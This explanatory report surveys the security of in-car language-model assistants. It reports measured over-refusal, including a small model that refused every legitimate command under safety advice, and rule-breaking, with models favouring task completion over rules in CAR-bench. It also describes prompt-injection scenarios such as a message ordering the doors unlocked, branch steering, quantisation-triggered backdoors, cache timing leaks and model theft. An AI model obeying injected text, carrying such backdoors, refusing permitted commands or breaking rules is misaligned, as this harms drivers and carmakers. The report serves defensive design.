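Separating cached text by account may not protect drivers whose carmaker sends all their requests through one account. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested a similar arrangement at OpenRouter, a company that forwards its users' requests to model providers under its own account. Fahey found no leaks between accounts when using three providers directly, but all three leaked between users through OpenRouter. Groq reused one user's cached text for another in every test that reported the result, while OpenAI did so in 4.8% of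 tests. The leak disappeared when users supplied their own provider credentials.

An attacker would find this cache leak harder to exploit in a car. They would need a way to send exact prompts under the carmaker's account, perhaps with a token taken from a head unit. They would also have to guess everything that comes before the private text, including the standing instructions. The method works better for confirming a suspicion, such as that a driver has an appointment at a certain clinic, than for reading an unknown calendar. Fahey warns that an attacker could rebuild prompts piece by piece, but tested only whether the cache leaked.

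Even if a server delays its fast replies, an attacker can still learn about the cache from the timing of their own unrelated requests. Sun and Xiao (2026) found in *Where the Savings Go* that when a server skips work for one request, every request waiting behind it also finishes earlier. They tested this on one vLLM server, replaying real traffic at up to half the server's capacity. With a single guess at a text of at least 256 tokens, the attacker's detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by at least 98 percentage points.

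Sun and Xiao recommend separate caches for users who must not learn about each other. A server can do this by adding a different secret value, called a salt, to each user's cache entries. A carmaker would have to supply one salt per driver, because the provider sees only the carmaker's account. The server would then have to process the standing instructions separately for each driver, which takes more computation.

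### Stealing a model from a car

Running the model in the car avoids the shared cache but gives the owner access to the hardware. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) profiles the owner as one type of attacker, who has unlimited time and can buy spare units to practise on.

At the December 2023 conference of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a team showed how it had gained full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer with voltage glitching, which briefly disturbs a chip's power supply to cause an error. Keysight (2024) identifies the computer as the HW3 version, taken from a recent car. According to CCC's *Back in the driver's seat*, the team could extract arbitrary code and user data, and it obtained a key that identifies the individual computer to Tesla's servers. The protections the team defeated were also meant to keep competitors from obtaining Tesla's machine-learning models.

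An attacker can also recover model weights from outside a chip by recording its electromagnetic emissions. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes BarraCUDA, an attack that did this to an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer for running neural networks. The attack targeted a type of network used for image processing, took about 15 million recordings over ten days, and required the attacker to know the network's structure. A language model has billions of weights, so copying them from memory or storage would be much more practical.

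Theft of the model costs the carmaker or its supplier money and makes other attacks easier. Chen and colleagues needed a model's internal parameters to design their altered audio clips, and a thief would have them. The thief could also try thousands of prompt injections without the carmaker noticing, or search the model for memorised personal data. Cars of the same type usually have the same weights, so a thief only needs to steal them from one car.

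**Secure boot** makes theft and tampering harder. When the computer starts, permanent code in the chip checks the signature on the next program and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each program then checks the next, up to the operating system, which can check the model file. Glitch attacks target these checks. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* points out that one successful fault can be enough if it hits a decision that other protections depend on. Chips can repeat important checks and shut down when they detect an abnormal voltage, though a skilled attacker may still get through.

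Encrypting the model's weights protects them in storage. The key should be kept in secure hardware that never releases it to ordinary software. But the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an attacker who controls the operating system can then copy them from memory.

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) protects a model's weights with TrustZone, a feature of many Arm processors that separates a protected area from the normal operating system. The system decrypts the weights and runs the model only in the protected area. A simple version would have added 11.6 seconds before the first word of a reply from an eight-billion-parameter model. TZ-LLM shortens this delay by loading and decrypting parts of the model while others are already running. In tests on a small development board, the first word took on average 5% to 28% longer than without protection, and the rest of the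 reply was generated at most 5% more slowly.

TZ-LLM would protect the weights from a malicious app or a hijacked head unit, but not from physical attacks on the memory chips or measurements like BarraCUDA's, both of which a car owner can attempt. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) lists another approach, in which developers shuffle the weights so that a copy is useless without information held in the protected area. A carmaker should still assume that someone will eventually extract the model, and should keep passwords and customers' data out of it.

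### Model files and the software that runs them

Opening some model files can give an attacker control of the computer. Files in Python's pickle format, which many developers have used for models, can contain instructions that run during loading. An attacker could add such instructions without changing the model's behaviour. Formats such as safetensors store only the weights and a description of them, so a carmaker should convert outside models to one of these formats on an isolated computer before using them.

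The inference software, which loads the model and calculates its output, can still have bugs when the model is stored in a safer format. Hou and colleagues cite a critical flaw in Ollama, CVE-2024-37032, that let outsiders run code on the server. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) also note in *LLM in the Middle* that reported flaws are increasing in all kinds of software for building and running language models.

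Hardware accelerators can also leak data. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors from manufacturers including AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. One program could read data that another had left in the processor's local memory, and the researchers used this to reconstruct a language model's replies. They did not demonstrate the attack on a head unit, but head units also run several programs on one graphics processor. Clearing the local memory between programs fixes the flaw.

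Carmakers can limit the damage from such flaws by running the inference software in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no access to the internet, the owner's tokens or the vehicle network. The inference software receives a prompt and returns text, and separate software handles the tool calls. An attacker who took over the inference software could write any tool call, but a successful prompt injection can already do much the same, so the enforcement layer should be designed to handle it. A flaw in the AI accelerator's driver software weakens the sandbox, because such software often runs with high privileges.

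### Behaviour that appears after compression

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. An eight-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, and half as much at eight bits. A simple version rounds each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step size *s*:

*ŵ* = *s* × round(*w* / *s*)

Compression rounds a model's weights. If it rounds to the nearest 0.1, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full models therefore produce the same compressed model. A malicious supplier can exploit this by releasing a full model that behaves well in tests but becomes harmful when compressed. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) first demonstrated this attack on large language models.

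*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a widely used file format with more complicated rounding. Across nine GGUF compression settings, compressed models wrote insecure code up to 88.7 percentage points more often than the full models, and inserted content chosen by the attacker into replies up to 85.0 points more often.

An assistant with tools can do more harm. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) planted backdoors in six tool-calling models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, a plausible size for a car. The backdoors made the models choose the wrong tool, add the attacker's text to a tool call or insert an advertisement. Each backdoor needed both compression and a trigger in the input. The trigger never worked in the full models, but it worked 76% to 100% of the time in the compressed ones, counting the most favourable of three compression formats for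 each model and task. In one demonstration, two servers loaded the same file. The full-precision server behaved normally, while the one that compressed the weights to four bits made the malicious tool call every time.

The attacker has to know the name of a tool in the victim's system. Liu and Yan expect attackers to choose common tools, such as one for sending usage data. A carmaker's tool names are harder to guess, but someone who takes apart a head unit may find them.

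None of these experiments used a car's assistant, and a carmaker that gets its model from a reputable supplier faces less risk. Still, testing the full model is not enough, and testing one compressed version may not be enough either. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) made translation models that confused friendly and enemy forces in up to 85% of test messages after compression and in none before. Whether the attack still worked under a different compression method depended on the method and the model, and could not be predicted from the number of bits alone.

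The carmaker therefore has to test the exact file that will run in the car, with the same inference software and settings. The tests also have to cover any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers add to a model for a particular task. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker supplies only an adapter and does not need to know how the victim will compress the model. Checking the base model's signature would not reveal the problem. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes repairing compressed models without knowing which attack, if any, they contain, but a repaired model also needs testing.

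### How an update should work

Designs differ between carmakers, but a well-protected over-the-air update goes roughly like this:

1. The carmaker calculates a hash of the new file. A separate, closely guarded computer then signs a short description, called a manifest, with the hash, the version number and the cars the update is for.
2. The car downloads both and checks the manifest's signature with a public key it already holds. It also hashes the file and compares the result with the manifest.
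3. The car compares the version number with a counter in secure hardware and rejects anything older. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall a genuine old version with a known flaw.
4. While the car is parked, it writes the update to a spare storage area and leaves the working version alone.
5. The car restarts and secure boot checks the new software. If the software fails to start or fails a self-test, the car returns to the previous version. If everything works, the car raises the counter.

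Raising the counter last lets the car recover from a bad update. If the carmaker discovers a problem weeks later, it can bring back the old model by signing it again under a new version number. The manifest should also cover the standing instructions, tool list, adapters and compression settings, because changing any of them can alter how the assistant behaves.

Real cars have failed at several of these steps. In tests described in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), researchers found private keys stored in one car's telematics unit and used them to intercept the car's connection to the cloud and add their own code to an update. The cockpit computer checked the update's hash but installed the update whatever the result. The researchers also installed altered software from a USB stick and made the infotainment system send an unauthorised request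 to roll back to an older version.

Encrypting updates makes them harder to study, but it can't replace signing them. VicOne's *Exposing the Risks* describes a researcher who decrypted a genuine infotainment update for their own car and exposed its entire code. If the car checks signatures properly, someone who has read the code still can't install a modified copy.

### Malware from a trusted updater

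In June 2026 Kaspersky found that criminals had been using an official updater to install malware on car head units. Kaspersky's *The invisible passenger in your car* traces the infections to TWCore, the program that updates Android head units with software from the Chinese company DoFun. TWCore receives messages that list apps to download, and one setting in these messages lets it install apps that the unit never had. The attackers used this setting to deliver JarService without drivers having to click on anything. JarService, which has no visible interface, then fetched more malware.

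The malware committed advertising fraud and relayed other people's internet traffic, making it appear to come from the car. It could also download and run any code the attackers chose. Kaspersky reported no attempt to operate vehicle functions. It attributed the campaign to the MoYu Group, which is linked to BADBOX, a large network of infected Android devices.

Kaspersky did not say how many units were infected. Its *Botnet on the road* notes that DoFun claims more than 30 million vehicle owners on its website, but that figure is for the company's customer base. One of the addresses that delivered JarService contains a date in November 2024, so the campaign may have run for a year and a half before anyone noticed.

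It is also unclear whether the infected head units were factory-fitted or aftermarket, because Kaspersky says only that head units can be either. Aftermarket units seem more likely, because the FBI had already warned in 2025 that BADBOX's successor was targeting them, according to The Record's *Hackers infecting Android car systems to build proxy botnet*. But the warning doesn't rule out factory-fitted units.

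The security company VicOne analyzed one version of TWCore and found few of the protections described above. According to VicOne's *How BADBOX-Linked Malware Turned Automotive Head Units into Proxy Nodes*, all devices shared the same built-in login details, and the update messages were neither encrypted nor signed. TWCore didn't verify the server's certificate. It checked downloads only with MD5, an old hash function, and anyone who can replace a file can also calculate the new file's MD5 hash. TWCore also had system-level privileges, so it could install apps silently.

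The shared login may explain how the attackers sent commands, but probably not the whole campaign. JarService came from the same internet domain as DoFun's update messages, which suggests that the attackers could also put files on the company's servers. If so, encrypting the connection to those servers would not have stopped the malware. Checking digital signatures on files could have stopped it, as long as the attackers couldn't use the signing key. DoFun told Kaspersky that it has fixed the problems.

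The campaign did not involve a language model, but an attacker with the same access could presumably replace an assistant's app, and its model too if the model is on the head unit.

### Releasing and withdrawing a model

A model with a valid signature may still behave badly, because the signature shows only that the carmaker approved it. Carmakers should repeat their security tests after every change, even when the new model scores better on ordinary benchmarks. A newer model can be easier to mislead, as Mistral Large 3 was in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. A cloud provider can also change a model without an update to the car, so the carmaker should ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes.

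A staged rollout limits the harm from faults that testing missed. The carmaker might send the updated model to 10,000 cars and wait a week before continuing. If a fault affects one car in 2,000, the chance that it appears in at least one of these cars is over 99% (1 − 0.9995^10,000). A backdoor that activates only on a specific trigger could still go unnoticed. If the update fixes a serious flaw, waiting leaves the remaining cars exposed, so urgent fixes need a faster schedule.

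The carmaker also needs a way to switch off the assistant remotely without disabling navigation, the defroster or emergency calls. It should be able to remove a single tool, so that drivers keep the heating controls when a flaw affects only the front trunk. The car should accept these commands only if they are signed, or an attacker could switch off the assistant across the fleet.

A carmaker can shut off a cloud model by no longer answering requests. A model in the car may not receive a shutdown command for weeks if the car is in an underground garage. One solution is to make the assistant's more sensitive tools stop working unless the server renews their approval every few days. Someone on a long trip through an area with no signal would also lose those tools, but could still use the car's buttons.

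### Fifteen years on the road

Carmakers have a legal duty to manage updates (covered in a later section), but cars often outlast the technology they depend on. When US mobile networks shut down their 3G services in 2022, many older cars lost their connected features. Model providers also tend to retire a model within a few years, so a car that relies on a cloud model will need a new model several times in its life, and each one needs security tests with that car's tools. A model stored in the car remains available, but the head unit may lack the capacity to run newer models that resist attacks better.

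Update signatures may also become insecure during a car's lifetime. Most use RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break, allowing an attacker to forge updates that every affected car would accept. The US standards agency NIST has proposed to stop approving these signatures after 2035, when a car built in 2026 will be only nine years old. Encrypted model weights are less of a concern because quantum computers would weaken the encryption normally used for large files much less.

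NIST published two replacements in August 2024, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Their signatures are much larger. A signature from a common version of ML-DSA takes 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature. The extra size makes no difference to a model file of several gigabytes, but it may be too much for a small control unit with little memory.

Replacing the key that secure boot uses is harder, because manufacturers often fix it permanently in the chip. If the chip can check only an old type of signature, no later update can fully fix the problem. New cars therefore need chips that already support a post-quantum scheme or let the carmaker add one securely. During the changeover, a car can require both an old and a new signature on each update, so an attacker has to break both. SLH-DSA is slower than ML-DSA and its signatures are even larger, but it relies only on hash functions,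 so it is a useful backup in case cryptographers find a weakness in ML-DSA.

The carmaker will eventually stop testing and updating the assistant in older cars. It should announce the end date when it sells the car. On that date, it should remove the assistant's tools that open things or send data, revoke its tokens, and leave the owner with controls that work without a model.

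## Deciding which commands the car carries out

A model that the carmaker has tested, signed and kept up to date can still write a tool call that the car should not carry out. The driver may have asked for something dangerous, the model may have misunderstood, or a text message may have contained a prompt injection. Software therefore has to decide whether the car should act on a tool call before the call reaches a control unit.

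### Why the words are not enough

If the driver says "unlock the doors" in a parked car, they probably want to let someone in, and the car can unlock. At motorway speed, the car should refuse the same request because a passenger could then open a door. If a passenger asks while the car is parked, the assistant might check with the driver first. If the assistant has no tool for controlling the locks, it should say so instead of reporting that the doors are unlocked.

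The decision has four inputs:

decision = *f*(command, speaker, vehicle state, available tools)

The command is the only input in ordinary language. The car already has exact data on its speed, its gear and the list of tools, and speaker verification can estimate who is talking.

### How often models decide wrongly

In September 2026, Diba Afroze and three colleagues published a test of this decision, *From Intent to Action*. They wrote 202 scenarios. Each gave a command, the speaker's role, whether the car had authenticated the speaker, any sign that the voice was a recording, the vehicle's state and the available tools. A model chose one of seven decisions, and the researchers compared its choice with a reference decision. The experiment used only text, with no car, simulator or recorded speech.

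The two Llama models ran on a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory, and the other three ran in the cloud. In 161 of the scenarios, the correct decision was something other than carrying out the command.

| Model | Matched the reference decision | Wrongly permitted (of 161) | Legitimate commands refused (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 6 (3.7%) | 17 (41.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 22 (13.7%) | 1 (2.4%) |
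| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 2 (1.2%) | 2 (4.9%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 3 (1.9%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1% | 2 (1.2%) | 0 |

The three cloud models did much better than the Llama models, but the differences among the cloud models could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B matched the reference more often than the smaller Llama model, but it wrongly permitted almost four times as many commands. The smaller model made fewer of these errors partly because it refused so many commands.

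The next table gives the share of correct answers for each reference decision.

| Reference decision | Scenarios | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the command | 41 | 29.3% | 78.0% | 85.4% | 97.6% | 95.1% |
| Refuse | 57 | 96.5% | 59.6% | 82.5% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| Ask what the speaker means | 20 | 30.0% | 55.0% | 75.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
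| Ask for confirmation | 20 | 0% | 45.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Leave it to the physical controls | 20 | 0% | 35.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| Respond to an emergency | 16 | 50.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Make no tool call, because no tool exists | 28 | 0% | 67.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 89.3% |

All three cloud models were less reliable at leaving functions to the physical controls than at asking for confirmation. In one case that called for the physical controls, a driver wanted to switch off lane assistance at highway speed. The Gemini models also gave the wrong answer in almost a quarter of the cases that called for a refusal, but in most of these errors they still did not carry out the command.

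#### Safety advice that blocked everything

Afroze and colleagues also gave Llama 3.2 3B three different sets of instructions. Given only the list of seven decisions, the model wrongly permitted 3 of the 161 commands and refused 37 of the 41 legitimate ones. Given general advice about vehicle safety, it wrongly permitted none but refused all 41 legitimate commands, so this result doesn't show that it could tell safe commands from unsafe ones.

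Detailed rules about speakers, vehicle states and tools cut the refusals to 17 and raised the overall match from under 30% to 40.1%, but wrong permissions rose to 6. The researchers ran this comparison only on their weakest model, so stronger models may respond differently.

#### What two errors in 161 can establish

Two errors in 161 is a rate of 1.2%, but the true rate could be quite different. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing at most two errors is

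P(at most 2) = (1 − *p*)^161 + 161*p*(1 − *p*)^160 + 12,880*p*²(1 − *p*)^159

This chance falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 4.4%. The chance of seeing two or more errors falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 0.15%, so the 95% interval runs from 0.15% to 4.4%, or from about one command in 670 to one in 23. Even a model that made no errors in the test could have a true error rate of up to 2.3%. A tester would need about 30,000 scenarios without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

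The calculation accounts only for chance. The researchers chose scenarios to cover different kinds of decision, not to match how often drivers say such things, so the rate does not predict what would happen on the road. The scenarios also included no adaptive attacks, in which an attacker keeps changing the wording until the attack works.

The test also assumed a correct transcript, as well as the correct speaker information mentioned earlier.

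Finally, the researchers set the reference decisions using the same detailed rules they gave the models, so the scores mostly measure how well a model applies written rules. Given the speaker's intent, an ordinary program could apply many of those rules exactly.

### Moving the rules out of the prompt

Models also break rules during longer conversations. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), by researchers at BMW and Augsburg University, simulates a car with 58 tools and 19 rules, and uses a language model to play the driver. One rule requires the assistant to check the weather before opening the sunroof and to ask for confirmation if rain is likely to get in. Another forbids high beams while the fog lights are on.

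On ordinary tasks, GPT-5 broke a rule 4% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 19% of the time. GPT-5 was evidently able to follow the rule to check the weather before opening the sunroof, but it did so only sometimes. Kirmayr and colleagues concluded that models tend to prioritize completing a request over following the rules.

The best model in the paper succeeded in all three attempts on 54% of tasks, averaged over the three task types. The CAR-bench website later listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 58%. These scores count harmless mistakes, such as asking an unnecessary question, as failures, so they don't measure danger directly.

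A developer can move many of the rules from the model's instructions into the code of the tools. *Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026) describes a system that did this for a competition based on the same simulated car. Its fog-light tool, for instance, applied the headlight rules itself, even if the model failed to follow them. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, the system succeeded in all three attempts at 60.0% of the hidden tasks, compared with 13.3% for the organisers' basic version. Matveev also changed how the model called tools and handled errors, so moving the rules accounts for only part of the gain.

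Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, used a language model to translate the written rules into code that checked every proposed action. Their system raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 50.0% to 53.3%, a difference of one task out of 30. Each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2 because the system often sent drafts back to the model for revision.

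Their design also shows how a reliability tool can differ from a security control. If one of its checks crashes, the system ignores that check so that a faulty check cannot block a good action. An attacker who could crash the check would therefore get past it. A security control should refuse the action when a check crashes.

### An enforcement layer, step by step

Kirmayr and colleagues note that in production cars, rule-based safety layers would typically check safety-critical actions again. Carmakers publish little about these layers, so the sequence below is a general design, starting after the model has written a tool call.

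1. **Validate the tool call.** The software checks that the tool exists and that every setting has the right type and an allowed value. In the system by Bouchekir and colleagues, a request to open the "FRONT" window fails because the tool accepts only names such as "DRIVER" and "PASSENGER". The software should reject a malformed call rather than guess what the model meant. Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the required format in 8.9% of the authorisation scenarios, so this will sometimes inconvenience drivers.

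2. **Check permission.** The software looks up who is speaking, whose account is signed in and what that person may do. It also checks whether outside text, such as a message or a web page, has entered the conversation. It must take all this from its own records, because a misled model could write "the driver has approved this" in a tool call.

3. **Check speed and gear.** These values should come from the car's own network. If one is missing or out of date, the software assumes that the car is moving. It should repeat the check just before acting, because the state can change in the meantime. GPT-5 took 22.7 seconds per call in the CAR-bench tests, which is long enough for a parked car to pull away.

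4. **Require a physical action for some functions.** The driver presses a button, which text in an email cannot do. The approval has to apply to one exact request. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, describe a way to ensure this for office agents. Their software calculates a code from the complete request and a secret key, and a separate program recalculates the code before it acts. If anybody changes the request after the approval, the codes no longer match and the program refuses. It also refuses an approval that is old or already used.

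5. **Carry out the call and log the result.** The log should contain the request, the rule that applied, the speed and gear, and what the car did. It doesn't need the whole conversation, which may be private. The assistant should base its reply on the recorded result, so that it does not report a locked door when the command failed.

The layer that checks commands should run on a computer other than the head unit, so that it still works if an attacker hijacks the head unit. Otherwise, the gateway's filter should at least repeat the checks on speed and command type.

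### One injected command

This hypothetical table contains rules for four kinds of function. The layer refuses anything that the table does not list.

| Function | Parked | Moving | Once outside text is in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Allow 16–28°C | Allow 16–28°C, but do not switch off the defroster | No change |
| Windows | Allow for the driver | Allow the driver to open them up to 25% | Also require a button press |
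| Door locks | Allow anyone to lock. Unlock for the driver after a button press | Allow anyone to lock. Refuse to unlock | Refuse to unlock |
| Driver assistance | Physical controls only | Physical controls only | Physical controls only |

Suppose a driver in a parked car asks to hear new messages, and one from a stranger contains a hidden instruction to unlock the doors. The instruction misleads the model into writing a tool call to unlock all the doors.

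The unlock call passes validation because its format is correct, and it passes the identity check because the driver is the owner and did speak. But the software has recorded that the conversation contains a stranger's message, so it blocks the call. It logs the attempt, and the assistant replies that it can't unlock the doors at the moment.

Without the table's last column, the request would have gone on to the speed check, which a parked car passes. The screen would then have asked the driver to press a button to unlock all doors. A driver who had only asked for messages would probably not press it, but relying on the driver is less certain than having the system refuse the request. On the motorway, the speed check would have blocked the request anyway.

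If the message had instead contained a command to set the cabin to 28°C, the car would have carried it out. The carmaker accepts this risk because a hot cabin does little harm and the driver can turn the heat down.

The rules also inconvenience honest users. If Jane's message is "I'm outside, let me in", the driver has to press the unlock button. That takes a second, but a similar rule for navigation would be much more annoying, because it would affect every request to go to an address Jane has sent.

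### Keeping outside text away from the choice of action

A developer can let outside text supply a value, such as an address, without letting it determine what the car does. This is an alternative to blocking a tool whenever outside text is present. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to apply this kind of restriction. The car examples in the table are hypothetical.

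| Pattern | Example in a car | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Action selector.** The model picks from fixed actions and never reads the results | "Warm my seat" becomes a seat command | Nothing through the results, but the assistant can't discuss them either |
| **Plan, then execute.** The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Read Jane's message, then start navigation | Change the destination |
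| **Map-reduce.** A separate model without tools reads each item and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Check each restaurant review for a mention of parking | Falsify the answer for their own review |
| **Dual LLM.** One model plans but never reads outside text. Another reads it but has no tools | The planning model passes on Jane's address without reading it | Change the address |
| **Code, then execute.** The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Find a charger, and look for another if it is busy | Change the values that the program uses |
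| **Context minimisation.** Software removes the user's request once the model has turned it into an action | A renter's request becomes a search, and the model writes its reply from the results alone | Influence the search |

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines several of these patterns with checks on where each value came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the design. For Jane's address, it would work like this:

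1. A "privileged" model receives only the driver's words. It writes a short program that fetches Jane's latest message, extracts the address and starts navigation.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns the address.
3. The software that runs the program labels the address as coming from Jane's message. The label stays with the address and with anything calculated from it.
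4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. The policy might accept an address from a known contact as a destination but not as the recipient of the driver's calendar.

An instruction in the message to unlock the doors has no effect, because the program has no step that unlocks them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this design formally. An injection cannot add a tool call to the fixed plan, but it can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses.

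An attacker can also use a wrong answer to choose between steps already in the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a web browser. If a car's plan includes a second charging station as a fallback, the false closure report described earlier would send the driver there without breaking any rule.

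Tracking the labels correctly is also difficult. Suppose a program messages a colleague "running late" only if the driver's calendar contains a clinic appointment. The message contains nothing from the calendar, but a colleague who knows how the program works can infer the appointment from it. The software therefore has to label the decision to send the message as well as the words in it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's tracking could miss leaks of this kind. They also found that CaMeL treated some untrusted values as trusted once a program had inserted them into a longer piece of text.

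### The cost in usefulness

Researchers have tested these designs on simulated office work and banking, not in cars. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection. *SPA* (2026) and *APPA* (2026) test other systems that track where data came from, and Ma and Schmid tested their approval system. The table compares each system with either a version without its main checks or an unprotected agent.

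| System | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks | Successful attacks without checks | Successful attacks with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, in the reruns | 67–71% | 37.5% | 5 of 622 | 0 of 588 |
| *SPA* | 53.0% | 29.0% | 4 of 949 | 0 of 949 |
| SecureClaw | 70.1% | 60.8% | 31.5% | 0.6% |
| *APPA* | 90–92.5% | 88–90% | 30–39.5% | 0 of 600 |

The rows come from different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The CaMeL row is the most informative for a carmaker. Even without policy checks, CaMeL kept the plan separate from outside text and stopped all but 5 of 622 attacks. Adding the checks stopped the rest but almost halved the number of tasks the agent could complete. A carmaker might therefore use fixed plans everywhere and apply strict checks on data only to tools that open things or send information.

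The *APPA* results suggest that losses may be smaller when the system can recover from a blocked action. Garby and colleagues instead let their agent mark certain outside data as acceptable while it was writing the plan, before it had read any of that data. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its checks, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

In both of those attacks, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file. The fake doctor's appointment described earlier poses the same problem in a car, and tracking cannot solve it.

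The low attack rates also call for some caution. *APPA* left the AgentDojo benchmark out of its tests because the newest models already resist that benchmark's standard attacks without any defence. A rate of zero on those attacks is therefore weak evidence that a system can resist an attacker who adapts to it.

The restrictions may limit car assistants less than office agents, because most requests to a car, such as warming a seat, need no outside text. But if a driver asks the assistant to "sort out whatever Jane's email asks for", the actions depend on the email's contents, and a fixed plan cannot handle the request.

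### Distraction, missing rules and harmful combinations

Confirmations distract drivers and lose their effect when there are too many. Someone who gives 20 commands a day and has to confirm each one would answer 7,300 questions a year, almost all of them about things they had just asked for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. A busy driver fits this description, although none of the experiments above measured how often real drivers would approve an injected command.

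The carmaker can keep confirmations rare by allowing harmless commands without asking and refusing dangerous ones outright. A physical control is often better than asking for confirmation, because a driver who presses the window switch requests and confirms the action in one movement, without reading anything.

Rules in code cannot cover every situation. A rule against unlocking the doors while the car is moving could keep them locked after a crash if the speed sensor fails and still reads 80 kilometres an hour. The inside door handles and any automatic unlocking after a crash should therefore work independently of the assistant. Refusing by default is safer for most functions, but the carmaker has to identify the exceptions in advance. A mistake in a rule also affects every car that uses it, whereas a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next.

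Some judgements cannot be written as rules. Bouchekir and colleagues point out that code can check whether the assistant asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether it should have asked. Their system did worst on ambiguous requests, succeeding in all three attempts on only 40% of them. The model still has to make these judgements, and the rules limit the damage when it gets them wrong.

The enforcement layer also has no control over advice. An assistant that wrongly tells a driver that overtaking on the right is legal makes no tool call for the layer to check. *DriveSafe* (Kumar, Tapwal and Maple, 2026) tested six older models with prompts that asked for unsafe or illegal driving advice, and the models refused between 19% and 58% of the technical prompts.

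Actions that are each permitted can still do harm together, as with the plug-ins that could jointly leak a driver's calendar. An attacker could also mist up the windscreen by having the assistant lower the temperature, turn down the fan and switch the air to recirculation, with every setting inside its allowed range.

Checking the state a command would produce helps prevent the misted windscreen. Before an action runs, the system by Bouchekir and colleagues estimates what the car's settings would be afterwards and applies the rules to them. If the driver asks for air conditioning while two windows are open more than 20%, the system determines that the assistant must also close both windows. A similar rule could keep enough warm air on the windscreen whatever the earlier sequence of commands. CaMeL's data labels address the calendar leak because they would show that an outgoing message contains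 part of the calendar.

The more tools an assistant has, the harder it is for a carmaker to review every combination of them. The simulated car in CAR-bench has 27 tools that change something, which gives 351 pairs and 2,925 groups of three. A team could review all the pairs by hand, but probably not the larger groups. It can instead cap how many changes the assistant makes in a minute and leave out tools that few drivers use.

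## Scoring the risks and meeting the rules

A carmaker cannot remove every harmful combination of tools, so it must decide which risks to reduce first and which to accept. The car industry does this with a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Regulators in many countries expect carmakers to assess the risks of an attack before selling a car, but give little guidance on doing this for a language model.

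### How a TARA works

The international standard ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, describes the procedure for scoring risks. The example here is a hypothetical attack in which a stranger's calendar invitation makes the assistant unlock a parked car.

1. **Assets.** The team lists what needs protection and what would happen if that protection failed. Here the asset is the unlock command, and the damage is that a thief takes a laptop from the car.
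2. **Threats.** The team describes how the damage could come about. In this case, somebody other than the owner causes the car to unlock.
3. **Impact.** The team rates the harm to road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe. It does this separately for safety, money, the operation of the car and privacy.
4. **Attack paths.** The team traces the steps an attacker would take. One path runs from the invitation through the calendar and the model to a tool call. Another uses a stolen session from the phone app and involves no model.
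5. **Feasibility.** The team rates each path from very low to high. A common method considers the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge that the attacker needs, and how often they get an opportunity.
6. **Risk.** The team combines impact and feasibility into a value from 1 to 5.
7. **Treatment.** The carmaker can avoid the risk by removing the unlock tool, reduce it with an enforcement layer, share it with a supplier or insurer, or accept it and record why.

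### Why a language model is hard to rate

Stappen and colleagues point out that engineers developed TARA for systems with predictable behaviour and well-defined interfaces. A forged CAN message that opens a door today will open it tomorrow, but a text that misleads a language model may work three times out of ten, and that rate may change when the provider replaces the model. A feasibility rating can therefore go out of date without any change to the car.

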